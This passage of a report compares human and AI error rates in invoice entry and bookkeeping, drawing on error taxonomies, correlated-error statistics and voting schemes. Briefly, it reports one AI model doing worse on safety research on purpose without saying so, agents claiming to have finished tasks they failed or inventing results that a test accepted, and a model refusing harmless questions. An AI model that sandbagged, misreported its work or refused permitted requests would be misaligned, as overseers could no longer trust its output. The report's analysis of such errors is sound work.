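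Gemini had an F1 score of 78.4% with instructions alone and 97.6% when it was also given three sample invoices in other layouts. Adding the samples made far more difference than changing the model's technical settings, which moved the score by less than one point. A published error rate for a model may therefore be of little use to an office that sets the model up differently. The same is true of clerks, who would also do better after seeing a few worked examples.

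At its best, Gemini got 3.8% of the values it returned wrong. At that rate, 7,640 of the office's 200,000 fields would be wrong, compared with 580 at the pooled rate for people typing from forms. The comparison isn't fair, because the model is old and the researchers converted each invoice to plain text, which scrambled some of the denser layouts, while a clerk would have read the original page.

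Gómez and Sánchez misreport their paper's only figure for human accuracy. They write that manual data entry can be up to 2,958% more error-prone than full automation, citing Barchard and Pace's 2011 experiment with students. That experiment did not test an automated method. The figure is the 31-fold difference in errors it found between visual checking and double entry, both done by hand.

### Bookkeeping with newer models

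The tests with the newest models are in bookkeeping, and most come from companies that sell financial software. Digits, one of these companies, is unusual because it also tested people. *Beyond the AI Hype* (2026), by Hapke, Pu and colleagues, describes how Digits hired 12 accountants, some of them students about to graduate, to categorize 2,000 real bank and card transactions. A panel of US accountants had reviewed the correct answers.

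The hired accountants got 79.1% of the transactions right, about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which got 78.8% on the same transactions. In a later round, according to Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*, five general-purpose models beat the accountants, and the best of them reached 81%. If the accountants' score was still 79.1%, the best model got only about 38 more transactions right out of 2,000.

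The people and the general-purpose models had the same information, which is a strength of the test, but they had very little of it. They saw a description, an amount and the company's list of categories, but not how the company had categorized similar payments before. For 10.4% of transactions, the three accountants who looked at the transaction each chose a different category. A bookkeeper who knows that the owner's taxi rides are always for client visits would probably do much better than these outsiders.

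The best general-purpose model's score rose from 81% to 87% when Digits gave it extra instructions and tools. Digits' own product scored 97.8%, but it is designed to use a company's past bookkeeping, which the accountants never saw. This result supports giving both clerks and machines access to past entries, but it doesn't show that the product is more accurate than a bookkeeper with the same access.

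Choosing a cost code for an invoice is a similar task. If each of the office's 10,000 invoices needs one code, then at the Digits error rates outside accountants would miscode 2,090, the best general-purpose model 1,900, and the same model with extra tools 1,300. The office's own clerks know its suppliers, so they would probably miscode fewer than 2,090.

Newer models do far better on tidier questions. DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026) has 101 invented tasks, from classifying a payment to closing the month's books. In the October version, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the best score, passing 91.1% of tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra 78.2%. Bacudo's *GPT-5.4 tops AI accounting test but errors remain high* (2026) reported that the best score in March was 77.3%. DualEntry has revised the test since then, so some of the improvement may not come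 from the models.

Three of the models got every transaction-classification task right, though there were only 13. In one example, the task is to decide where to record a $450 payment to Staples, and the answer is office supplies. The Digits study used real transactions, and the average company had 92 categories to choose from. The best general-purpose model got about one in five wrong. An office could use either figure to describe AI's accuracy at "transaction classification".

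The ranking of models changes from test to test. Digits lists current models in what appears to be order of accuracy, with GPT-6 Luna highest among the general-purpose models. The hired accountants are listed just below GPT-6 Luna and one setting of Gemini 3.8 Flash. In DualEntry's test, GPT-6 Luna came last of 29 models. DualEntry didn't test any people, so its results can't show whether a bookkeeper would pass more than 91.1% of the tasks.

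People were far ahead on harder work. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) built 160 month-end tasks around ten invented companies for *APEX-Accounting*. Even the tasks labelled "data entry" required a median of six files. Experts wrote criteria for each task, such as stating the correct total for a group of bills. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, meeting 56.4% of the criteria, but on a single attempt it met every criterion on only 9.5% of tasks.

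As a quality check, independent experts solved 20 of the tasks from scratch. Their answers differed from the key on 3 of 276 criteria, or 1.1%, which is the closest the study comes to a human error rate. All three differences were in one task, which the team sent back for revision, so the experts may not have been at fault.

The way the tasks were chosen makes the gap look larger than it would be in ordinary bookkeeping. Benchek and colleagues started with 599 tasks, on which frontier models scored consistently high, and kept a set on which three of those models did poorly. The experts also worked on tasks that earlier reviewers had checked for a single clear answer. Still, selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 1.1% and 43.6%, especially as Claude Fable 5 wasn't one of the models used to choose the tasks. Experienced accountants were probably more reliable than the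 best AI on this kind of work in July, though models released since then may have narrowed the gap.

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six older or smaller models could turn bundles of invoices, statements and contracts into a balance sheet. The best model got 46% of the sheets exactly right, and the study had no human baseline. DeepSeek Chat produced a correct balance sheet 6.7% of the time on its own, but 47.3% of the sheets were correct when ordinary accounting software added up its entries. Clerks rarely add up a ledger by hand, so a fair test should let the AI system use the same software.

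*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) found that human experts did better on average than a frontier model at writing code for a data analysis, and that the experts' results varied less. In a field study reported by MIT Sloan, accountants who used AI closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner and kept more detailed ledgers, but neither finding measures their error rate.

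### Results by task

In both studies where people corrected an AI's drafts, the two together made fewer errors and worked faster than people alone, even with old or small models. Without human correction, the best general-purpose models categorise transactions about as accurately as outside accountants, and may be slightly more accurate.

People did better than AI at interpreting medical reports, but only against models small enough for a hospital to run itself, and the answer key in one of the two studies favoured people. People also did better on difficult month-end accounting.

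None of these studies offers a fair comparison for plain invoice entry, which is most of the office's work. The human error rates come from people typing medical forms, and the AI rate comes from a 2024 model reading artificial electricity bills. The studies don't cover insurance claims, medical billing codes or spreadsheets either.

The table gives error rates per item unless it states otherwise.

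| Task | People | AI | How comparable | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data from medical papers | 11.0% | 9.0%, with a person checking | Good for the team, but says nothing about AI alone; 2023–24 models | Gartlehner and colleagues |
| Finding facts in long patient records | 32% | 11%, with a person correcting | Fair for the team; four clinicians and a weak answer key | Neuse and colleagues |
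| Filling in fields from ultrasound reports | 1.6% | 14.0% | Same reports and key, but one person and a small model | Li and colleagues |
| Recording metastasis sites | 1.6% | 2.4% | Key favours people; mid-sized 2025 model | Passweg and colleagues |
| Classifying response to treatment | 14.0% | 21.7% | Key favours people; mid-sized 2025 model | Passweg and colleagues |
| Categorising transactions | 20.9% | 19%, or 13% with extra tools | Same limited information for people and the basic model; vendor's test | Digits |
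| Choosing a hospital department | 50.9% (nurses) | 40.2% (average of 14 models) | Same cases, but only partly clerical | *Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models* |
| Hard month-end accounting | 1.1% of criteria | 43.6% of criteria | Weak; tasks chosen because AI found them hard, and people did only 20 | Benchek and colleagues |
| Extracting data from surgical papers | not measured | about 15%, including incomplete answers | None; human answers assumed correct | Vivekanantha and colleagues |
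| Reading electricity invoices | not measured | 3.8% of returned values | None; 2024 model and artificial invoices | Gómez and Sánchez |
| Short accounting tasks | not measured | 8.9% of tasks | None; current models but no people | DualEntry |

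## Whether human error categories fit AI

The research assistant and the AI models that filled in the same ultrasound reports differed in both the number and the kinds of mistakes they made. The assistant sometimes read a three-part measurement correctly but failed to split it across the three fields the database required. The best model more often made mistakes with medical terms and negated findings. An office can't learn from error rates alone which fields to check, or whether its checks designed for clerks will catch an AI system's errors. It has to sort the errors into categories, and researchers have spent decades devising categories for human errors.

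### Four schemes for human errors

Swain and Guttmann divide errors into omissions, where a person leaves out a step, and commissions, where a person does a step wrongly, for example by choosing the wrong item or working in the wrong order.

The psychologist James Reason sorted errors by what the person intended. Panko (2008) explains in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* that Reason's term "mistake" means a wrong plan, even if the person carries it out perfectly. If the plan is right, the error is either a slip, which is a faulty action such as hitting the wrong key, or a lapse, which happens in the person's head and is usually a failure of memory. Reason also had a category for violations, which *OntoPret* (2025), a framework for interpreting human behaviour, describes as intentional, such as taking a shortcut on purpose.

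Jens Rasmussen's categories go back to a 1974 study in which he and a colleague watched experienced electricians look for faults. Much of the time, the electricians relied on practised skills, such as using a voltmeter. When that wasn't enough, they applied rules they had learned, such as checking first that the device was plugged in. They reasoned from general knowledge only when no rule fitted. People can make errors at each level.

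Panko and Halverson designed their 1996 scheme for spreadsheets. Mechanical errors are typing and pointing errors, logic errors are wrong formulas, and omissions are things that should be in the spreadsheet but aren't.

| Scheme | Category | Example in the invoice office |
|---|---|---|
| Swain and Guttmann | Omission | The clerk leaves the tax code blank |
| | Commission | The clerk enters the delivery date as the invoice date |
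| Reason | Slip | The clerk means to type 450 but types 540 |
| | Lapse | The clerk takes a phone call and then misremembers the total |
| | Mistake | The clerk thinks ladders count as maintenance, but the office's rule is equipment |
| | Violation | The clerk skips the purchase-order check to finish early |
| Rasmussen | Skill-based | The clerk's finger lands one key to the right |
| | Rule-based | The clerk applies the usual tax rate to an exempt supplier |
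| | Knowledge-based | The clerk has never seen a foreign credit note and works out the wrong treatment |
| Panko and Halverson | Mechanical | The clerk points a formula at the wrong cell |
| | Logic | The formula charges tax on a total that already includes tax |
| | Omission | The total leaves out the delivery charge |

The schemes for classifying human error overlap. *Thinking is Bad* (2008), a paper on spreadsheet errors, treats Rasmussen's skill-based errors as slips or lapses, and his rule-based and knowledge-based errors as kinds of mistake.

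### What an error looks like and why it happened

Some of these categories describe the visible error, and others name its cause. Omission and commission describe the visible error, since anyone with the invoice can see that a tax code is missing. Reason's and Rasmussen's categories describe what happened in the person's head. Panko and Halverson's scheme mixes the two, because calling a wrong formula "mechanical" or "logic" requires guessing how it came about.

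The cause of an error can be hard to guess. When Panko and Halverson sorted 209 errors from an experiment, they disagreed about only one error, which three people had made by adding expenses to revenue instead of subtracting them. One researcher called this a logic error and the other a mechanical one. The cell would look the same whether someone had pressed the wrong key or misunderstood how to calculate income.

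Categories based on what an error looks like can also group errors whose causes need different remedies. In a collection of spreadsheets by 82 people, 41% of the errors were mechanical. Panko later split these into slips (19% of all errors) and lapses (22%). Many of the lapses came from reading a long series of unit costs, which seems to have overloaded people's memories. A better keyboard wouldn't prevent such lapses, but showing fewer numbers at a time might.

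Finished work rarely shows what caused an error. *Thinking is Bad* calls it questionable to apply Rasmussen's levels to a finished spreadsheet, because a researcher normally has to hear people think aloud to know whether they are following a rule or reasoning from general knowledge. If an auditor finds a ladder booked as maintenance, the clerk may have clicked the wrong line, forgotten the rule or never learned it, but the auditor can at least ask the clerk which it was.

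Sorting errors into even rough types is useful, because some types go uncorrected much more often than others. Panko describes a study by Allwood in which students made 327 errors while solving mathematical problems. The students noticed 83% of their errors in carrying out a step, but none of the steps they had skipped. Skipped steps were 9% of the errors they made but 29% of those left uncorrected at the end.

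### Trying the categories on AI

In the ultrasound study, the best model got 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers right, but only 80.0% of free-text fields and 77.3% of fields with a set list of choices. It left out findings, put terms in the wrong category and mishandled negation. An example of a negation error would be recording a nodule when the report says "no nodule".

Li and colleagues conclude that people and models fail in complementary ways. Their evidence is strong that the assistant did better than the model on text and choice fields. Even if all of the assistant's errors, about 145, had been in those fields, the assistant's error rate there would have been 1.7%, compared with more than 20% for the model. The evidence that the model did better on dates and numbers is weaker, because these made up only eight of the 185 fields, the model also failed to split some measurements, and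 Li and colleagues describe the assistant's errors without counting them by type.

Categories that describe the visible error apply easily to both the human assistant and the model. Leaving a measurement unsplit is a commission in one field and an omission in the other two, and recording a nodule that isn't in the report is a commission. Categories that describe the cause are harder to apply. The human assistant may have forgotten the rule about splitting measurements, never learned it, or ignored it because it was tedious, but it isn't obvious what it would mean for the model to have done any of these.

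*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI errors more directly, though on puzzles rather than clerical work. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For each wrong answer, the researchers had an AI model start with a program that solves the puzzle correctly and look for small changes that would make it produce the wrong answer. This worked for about half of the human errors and 52% to 63% of the AI errors. The researchers then sorted the altered programs by how they differed from the correct one.

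People and AI most often went wrong by using the wrong feature of the examples, for instance by recolouring the rightmost object when the rule was to recolour the odd one out. This error accounted for 45% of the human errors that the programs could reproduce and 43% to 64% of the AI errors, depending on the model and its settings. A clerk or an AI system would make a similar error on an invoice by taking the date in the top right corner as the due date because the due date was there on the last three invoices.

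The researchers also trained classifiers to tell human errors from AI errors. Given one of each from the same puzzle, the classifiers correctly identified which was which 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They scored 68% to 77% on AI configurations that were less accurate than people. On the two that were more accurate than people, they scored 57% to 63%, which isn't reliably better than chance.

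So the errors of stronger models may look more like ours. However, the classifiers used only rough counts of the operations in each program and might have missed subtler differences. The researchers also filtered the human answers to favour conceptual errors over procedural ones, so the study provides little evidence about slips. People and AI tended to fail on different puzzles, and their success rates were only weakly correlated (0.30 to 0.34). Clerks and AI might therefore make the same kinds of error but on different invoices.

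AI agents, which use software tools to work through a task in many steps, can also make mistakes along the way. In *Taxi* (2026), Dar analysed four agents that checked 2,737 warnings about possible security flaws in software. The table gives their mistakes per 1,000 steps, counting each step as one opportunity for error.

| Mistake | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek R1 |
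|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a tool the wrong details, such as a file that doesn't exist | 8.7 | 19.3 | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| Repeating a request unchanged after it failed or was answered | 2.6 | 11.0 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Drawing a conclusion from a failed or empty search | 0.0 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| Investigating inefficiently | 16.8 | 13.6 | 17.6 | 27.0 |

These are minimum rates, because Dar categorised only the 5% of sampled steps that a screening model ranked as most suspect. The models studied date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

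Drawing conclusions from empty searches could cause serious problems in an invoice office. An agent might search the supplier list under a misspelled name, find nothing and open a duplicate account. If each invoice took ten steps, DeepSeek's rate would mean 560 such conclusions over 10,000 invoices, while Claude's would mean almost none. Clerks can make the same mistake, so the category fits AI well, but the error rate has to be measured on the AI system itself.

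### Simple questions that AI gets wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on questions most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The test has 136 sets of four closely related questions. The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try, but they answered all four questions in a set correctly four times each for an average of only 85.8% of sets. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so for 92.4%.

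An office usually processes each invoice once, so the single-try figure is closer to an error rate than the stricter figure is. The stricter figure shows why small tests can mislead. A system that reads one invoice from a supplier correctly may still misread the next one, or the same one on another run.

People correctly answered 90.8% of the final questions they saw, but the test doesn't show that they are more consistent, because each person answered a question only once and saw none of its variants. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one AI model had failed during development, so the error rates are probably higher than on ordinary questions.

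About 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. In the final test, the models got 98% of the mathematical questions right and 83% of the visual ones. The order was reversed for people, who were most accurate on visual questions (84%) and least accurate on mathematical ones (76%) across the larger pool from which the test was built. The two sets of questions differ, so only the order is comparable, but the reversal suggests that a manager who knows which fields give clerks trouble could easily check the wrong fields on an AI system's invoices.

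### Which categories carry over

Adjudicators can apply visible categories using only the document and the answer. They can record that a field is blank, or that its value comes from the wrong line, without knowing whether a person or an AI system filled it in. To call the error a lapse, they would need to know who made it, and they would still be guessing.

One objection is that some AI errors look just like human slips. In 42 of the 132 failures on simple text procedures in *Humanity's First Exam*, models worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. In 8% of all wrong answers, models either gave the familiar answer to an altered question, such as a well-known riddle with one condition changed, or accepted a false premise. A clerk who types last month's amount on a regular bill out of habit makes a similar error.

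Such errors may fairly be called slips, but the remedies for a clerk's errors may not work for AI. For a clerk, a slip suggests a better screen, a lapse suggests a checklist, and a mistake suggests training. Li and colleagues told their model which seven fields mattered most, much as a supervisor might warn a clerk to take care. Average accuracy rose only from 87.0% to 88.8%, a small change compared with the variation between reports.

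Supplying missing knowledge seems to work better. In *Agent-Diff* (2026), Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson tested nine models on tasks in office software for messaging, calendars, files and project tracking. When they included the relevant software manual, the share of runs with reasoning failures fell by 25.9 percentage points and the share with invented information fell by 21.2. We would expect roughly the same of a new clerk given a manual. The human category of knowledge-based mistakes is therefore a useful hint about AI errors, although it took an experiment to show this.

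Researchers who classify AI errors also have trouble identifying causes. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) sorts errors by the skill the model failed to show, and has a category called "Hard to Analyze" for errors with no clear explanation. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), Rahman, Kim and colleagues had two AI judges sort 6,967 mistakes by agents. The judges' agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.66 on ten broad families, such as planning and memory, but only 0.30 on the detailed categories. Both judges were Gemini models, so they may share biases that lead them to agree on a wrong explanation.

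An office can investigate an AI error better than a clerk's error because it can run the same invoice again with a cleaner scan or shorter instructions and see whether the error disappears over several runs. A clerk who has already seen the invoice can't repeat the task afresh. For both, it makes sense to count errors by their visible type and treat any proposed cause as a guess to test.

### What to add to the list

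The category "commission" covers every wrong value, which makes it too broad for checking AI output. A mistyped invoice number and an invented one are both commissions, but they may need different checks. People also invent answers. In *Humanity's First Exam*, three of four people named a real treaty when the question was about an event that never happened. But AI systems may invent answers where a clerk would leave a blank. In one *Agent-Diff* task, a model tried the wrong function, got nothing back and reported that it had finished. Rahman and colleagues likewise found an agent that made up a result it should have computed, and the automatic test still marked the run as solved.

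Another useful addition is a layout misreading that repeats down the page. Li and colleagues found that unusually formatted reports set off a series of errors, much as a missed town heading can in the American Medical Directory. Clerks also type whole runs of answers into the wrong columns. In both cases the office should record the original misreading as well as the number of wrong fields, because one correction may fix them all. Rahman and colleagues similarly distinguish root errors from the errors that follow from them. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes in their study, but most resulted from an earlier error.

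AI systems can also lose track of an instruction in a long input, though the evidence for this is weaker. In *Agent-Diff*, the models sometimes received all four software manuals when they needed only one. On project-tracking tasks, this lowered the average score by 4.0 points compared with no manual, while the relevant manual alone raised it by 1.7. Across all the tasks, however, the extra manuals made almost no difference. An office can still record every case where the output breaks a written rule, such as "leave the due date blank if the invoice doesn't give one". If a clerk broke the rule, it might be a lapse or a violation, but the adjudicator doesn't have to decide which.

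Finally, a system may return no answer. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the harmless questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, and some smaller models ran out of space before they answered. Both are omissions, but they are easy to distinguish from fields that a system overlooked.

The next table sorts the errors from the earlier invented test of 600 invoices, in which the clerks got 60 fields wrong and the AI system got 36 wrong. The breakdown by category is also invented.

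| Visible error | Clerks | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Field left blank | 12 | 3 |
| Wrong digits or letters | 27 | 4 |
| Wrong choice from a list | 15 | 7 |
| Value from elsewhere on the page | 6 | 14 |
| Value that isn't on the page | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 60 | 36 |

The system makes fewer errors than the clerks, but 22 of its 36 are misplaced or invented values, compared with six of the clerks' 60. If the 14 misplaced values all come from one supplier's two-column layout, a single change to the instructions might prevent them. To catch the eight invented values, the office could automatically check that each value appears in the text of the invoice. Neither change would prevent many of the clerks' errors.

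### Conditions that make AI errors more likely

An office that measures an AI system's errors should record conditions such as unusual layouts and long inputs. These play the same role as performance-shaping factors in HRA, although the multipliers for humans don't apply to AI.

Image quality is probably the most important factor for scanned invoices. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the nine best models got 83% to 97% of text-only sets completely right, but 64% to 89% of sets with pictures. Partly hidden or overlapping objects contributed to 16% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined. On an invoice, the equivalent might be a stamp across the total or a fold through the account number. The pictures in the test included generated scenes, photographs, diagrams and screenshots, so the drop may be larger or smaller for scanned paper.

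Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering, and its effect depends on the task. When Kelly and colleagues turned it down for Gemini 4 Carbon, the share of sets it got completely right fell from 97.5% to 55.1% for mathematical sets, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% for visual sets. More reasoning might therefore help a system add up an invoice but do little for reading a smudged digit. In the study of grid puzzles, less reasoning also changed the type of error. At the lowest setting, one model's accuracy fell from 72% to 25%, and its wrong answers came from simpler rules.

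Small changes in wording or detail can matter too. When one of the 12 best models failed any question in a set of four, it usually failed just one and answered the other three correctly every time. In one set, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which drew 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three drew 11 in total. An office that tests one version of its instructions on one sample invoice could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often the model makes mistakes.

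Accuracy can also differ greatly between versions of a model. Claude Fable 5.1 got 49.7% of the sets completely right, and Fable 5.2 got 73.7%. Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon scored 85.8% and its more expensive flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5%, though that difference could be due to chance.

### Poor work on purpose

HRA normally leaves out deliberate harm. Even a violation is usually a shortcut by someone who wants to get the job done. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so. An office therefore can't assume that every AI error is accidental, or that a system's error rate on one kind of work will hold for another.

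In invoice entry, a wrong amount is much more likely to come from a bad scan or a confusing layout than from a deliberate error. A separate category for deliberate errors wouldn't help much, because a wrong amount looks the same whatever caused it. The office can instead compare error rates across kinds of work, using documents of similar difficulty. If the system does much worse on one kind and neither the documents nor the instructions explain it, someone should investigate before relying on the system for that work.

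## When errors coincide

A hundred clerks and one AI system can have the same error rate and still expose an office to very different risks. Suppose both get the total wrong on 1% of invoices, or 100 out of 10,000 on average. If the clerks' errors are scattered typing slips, almost every batch of 10,000 will have close to 100 wrong totals. If the AI system's errors come from misreading particular layouts, it may get every invoice from one supplier wrong and none from the next. Some batches would then have no wrong totals, and others would have several hundred.

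### How much the total can vary

The variance of the number of errors measures this spread. Suppose n invoices each have an error probability p and fall into groups of m, such as all the invoices from one supplier. The correlation between errors on two invoices in the same group is ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that the whole group is right or wrong together. Then:

variance of the number of errors = n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

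Survey statisticians call the last bracket the design effect. It grows with m because each invoice shares a possible cause of error with m − 1 others. The table applies the formula to 10,000 invoices, 100 from each of 100 suppliers, with an error probability of 1%. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and shows how far a batch's error count typically is from the average of 100.

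| Correlation within a supplier | Design effect | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 197 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 1,079 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 5,000 | 71 |
| 1 | 100 | 9,900 | 99 |

If errors were unrelated, about 95% of batches would have between 80 and 120 wrong totals. If the correlation were 1, 37% of batches would have none, 37% would have exactly 100 and 26% would have 200 or more. An office that tried such a system on one batch could easily see no errors and conclude that the system was perfect.

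Correlated errors also make a test less informative. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so checking all 10,000 invoices estimates the system's long-run error rate about as precisely as checking 917 unrelated ones (10,000 ÷ 10.9).

Even a tiny correlation matters in a large group. If a badly worded instruction could affect all 10,000 invoices, a correlation of 0.001 gives a design effect of 11. Clerks can have the same problem if they all learned a wrong rule from the same manual, but one clerk's misunderstanding affects only that clerk's invoices.

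### Dependence between checks

Errors that coincide also make checks less useful. In an example from Swain and Guttmann, an operator has to reopen two valves after maintenance, and the system fails only if both stay shut. The operator has a 1% chance of forgetting each valve. Because the valves are next to each other, an operator who forgets one is sure to forget the other, so both stay shut 1% of the time. If the two lapses were independent, both would stay shut only 0.01% of the time, a hundredth as often.

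THERP has five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. The SPAR-H worksheets that Kelly and Boring reproduce use the same five levels, and the formulas below come from those worksheets. N is the rate at which the second check would miss errors if it were independent of the first. The last two columns assume that each check misses 10% of errors and that there are 2,000 wrong fields to find.

| Dependence | Chance that the second check misses an error the first missed | Both miss | Errors left |
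|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 20 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 1.45% | 29 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 2.3% | 46 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 5.5% | 110 |
| Complete | 1 | 10% | 200 |

Each formula increases N by a fraction of the difference between N and 1. The fraction is a twentieth for low dependence, a seventh for moderate and a half for high. If both checks have the same miss rate, this fraction equals the correlation between their misses. The five levels, from zero to complete dependence, then correspond to correlations of 0, 0.05, 0.14, 0.5 and 1, which researchers can compare with measured correlations.

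A SPAR-H analyst chooses the level of dependence by considering whether the same people do both tasks, whether the tasks are close in time and place, and whether the second task offers any new cues. If a clerk rechecks an invoice at the same desk straight after typing it, the analyst assigns complete dependence. If a different clerk rechecks it, the analyst assigns moderate dependence when the check happens soon afterwards and low dependence when it happens later.

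The worksheets also limit the estimated benefit of adding more checkers. They require analysts to assume at least moderate dependence for a third failure in a row, and at least high dependence for a fourth. Suppose four clerks check the same entries on different days, and each clerk working alone would miss 10% of errors. If their misses were independent, 0.01% of errors would get past all four. With low, moderate and high dependence for the second, third and fourth clerks, 0.18% would. The fourth clerk then catches less than half of the errors that the first three missed.

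Some specialists think analysts overuse these adjustments. *Assessing dependency in SPAR-H* assumes that dependence should not come up often, and gives guidance on avoiding overuse. In the invoice office, a check against the purchase order may need little or no adjustment, because it relies on a different document. An adjustment is easier to justify for a second look at the same smudged page.

### Shared causes and difficult cases

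Reliability engineers often use a simpler model for equipment. In 1975 Karl Fleming proposed the beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its backup. A flood in a room that houses two pumps is one such cause. If each pump fails with probability Q:

chance that both fail = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

For two checks that each miss 10% of errors, a beta factor of 0.1 gives a joint miss rate of 1.8%, which is between the rates for low and moderate dependence. Shared causes matter more as the individual checks improve. If each check missed 0.1% of errors, with the same beta factor, both would miss 0.01%, about 100 times the rate for independent checks.

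*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programmers who work separately make independent errors. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The programs used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers ran every program on one million test cases.

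Individual programs failed on about 0.07% of cases on average, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

Difficult cases can make readers' errors coincide even when the readers have nothing else in common. Suppose two readers, human or AI, each get 0.1% of fields wrong on clean scans and 10% wrong on poor ones, and a tenth of the office's 200,000 fields are on poor scans. Each reader's overall error rate is 1.09%. Multiplying that rate by itself suggests that both would be wrong on about 24 fields. But on the 20,000 poorly scanned fields alone, both would be wrong on 1% (10% × 10%), or 200 fields.

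In THERP, a condition that makes both tasks harder doesn't by itself count as dependence. Kelly and Boring explain that stress, for example, creates dependence only if it changes how the tasks are related, as when stressed operators start leaving decisions to their supervisor. An analyst who knows which scans are poor can separate them from the good ones and multiply the error rates within each group. An office that has only overall error rates can't do this, so it has to allow for dependence.

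### How often AI models share mistakes

AI models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

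Using a second company's model reduced shared errors only a little. After allowing for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. A different brand also doesn't guarantee a different model. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them.

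More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. This is a concern for an office that hopes to avoid shared errors by buying two excellent systems. Mistakes in the answer keys may explain part of the effect. If a key is wrong, two models that answer correctly both count as wrong and appear to share a mistake. Such questions make up a larger fraction of the recorded errors of more accurate models.

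Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. Models less accurate than the grader scored too high, because the grader marked shared mistakes as correct. An office that uses one AI system to check another could overestimate the second system's accuracy in the same way.

Calculation errors follow a similar pattern. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 500 everyday problems, such as working out the balance of a savings account. The models solved 45% to 63% of them, and the correlations between their errors were about 0.40 to 0.65. If these are correlations between right and wrong answers on individual problems, they are close to THERP's high dependence. However, when models failed the same problem, they often made different types of error. Answers also had to match the reference calculator to the last displayed digit, so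 models that round in similar ways would have failed together.

None of these tests used invoices. Multiple-choice questions have only a few wrong answers, while an eight-digit number can be misread in millions of ways, so two systems should agree on a wrong value less often when reading a smudged invoice number. They could still agree often when another value on the page is easy to mistake for the right one, such as the delivery date next to the invoice date. Two systems can also share an earlier step, as in the American Medical Directory study, where four of the five workflows used the same text-recognition software.

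### Voting and repeated runs

A common way to improve reliability is to ask several models and take the majority answer. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tried this with 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of them, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

The majority vote was about ten percentage points more accurate than the 15 models' average of 74.6%, but less accurate than the best model. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help therefore depends on the alternative. The vote was less accurate than the best model because the weaker models had equal votes and often made the same mistakes. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote at that average accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time.

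When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of these failures were caused by problems with the questions. A few asked about an attached document that the models never received, at least one depended on a court ruling too recent for their training, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Using a larger panel of models or lawyers wouldn't solve these problems.

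At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. This figure overstates what the models could achieve together, since an office wouldn't know which one to believe. Some of the correct answers that only one model gave were probably lucky guesses, because each question had only four options.

Some proposals for business use start from the assumption that errors are independent. In Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, researchers at the AI company Lyzr propose splitting work into small steps, running each step several times on various models and accepting the majority answer. If each run is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least three of five are wrong is:

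10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For an error rate of 5%, this comes to about 0.12% (the paper gives 0.11%). The paper reports that using up to 13 runs lowers the rate to 3.4 errors per million. Across the office's 200,000 fields, these rates would produce 10,000 errors with one run, about 230 with five and fewer than one with 13.

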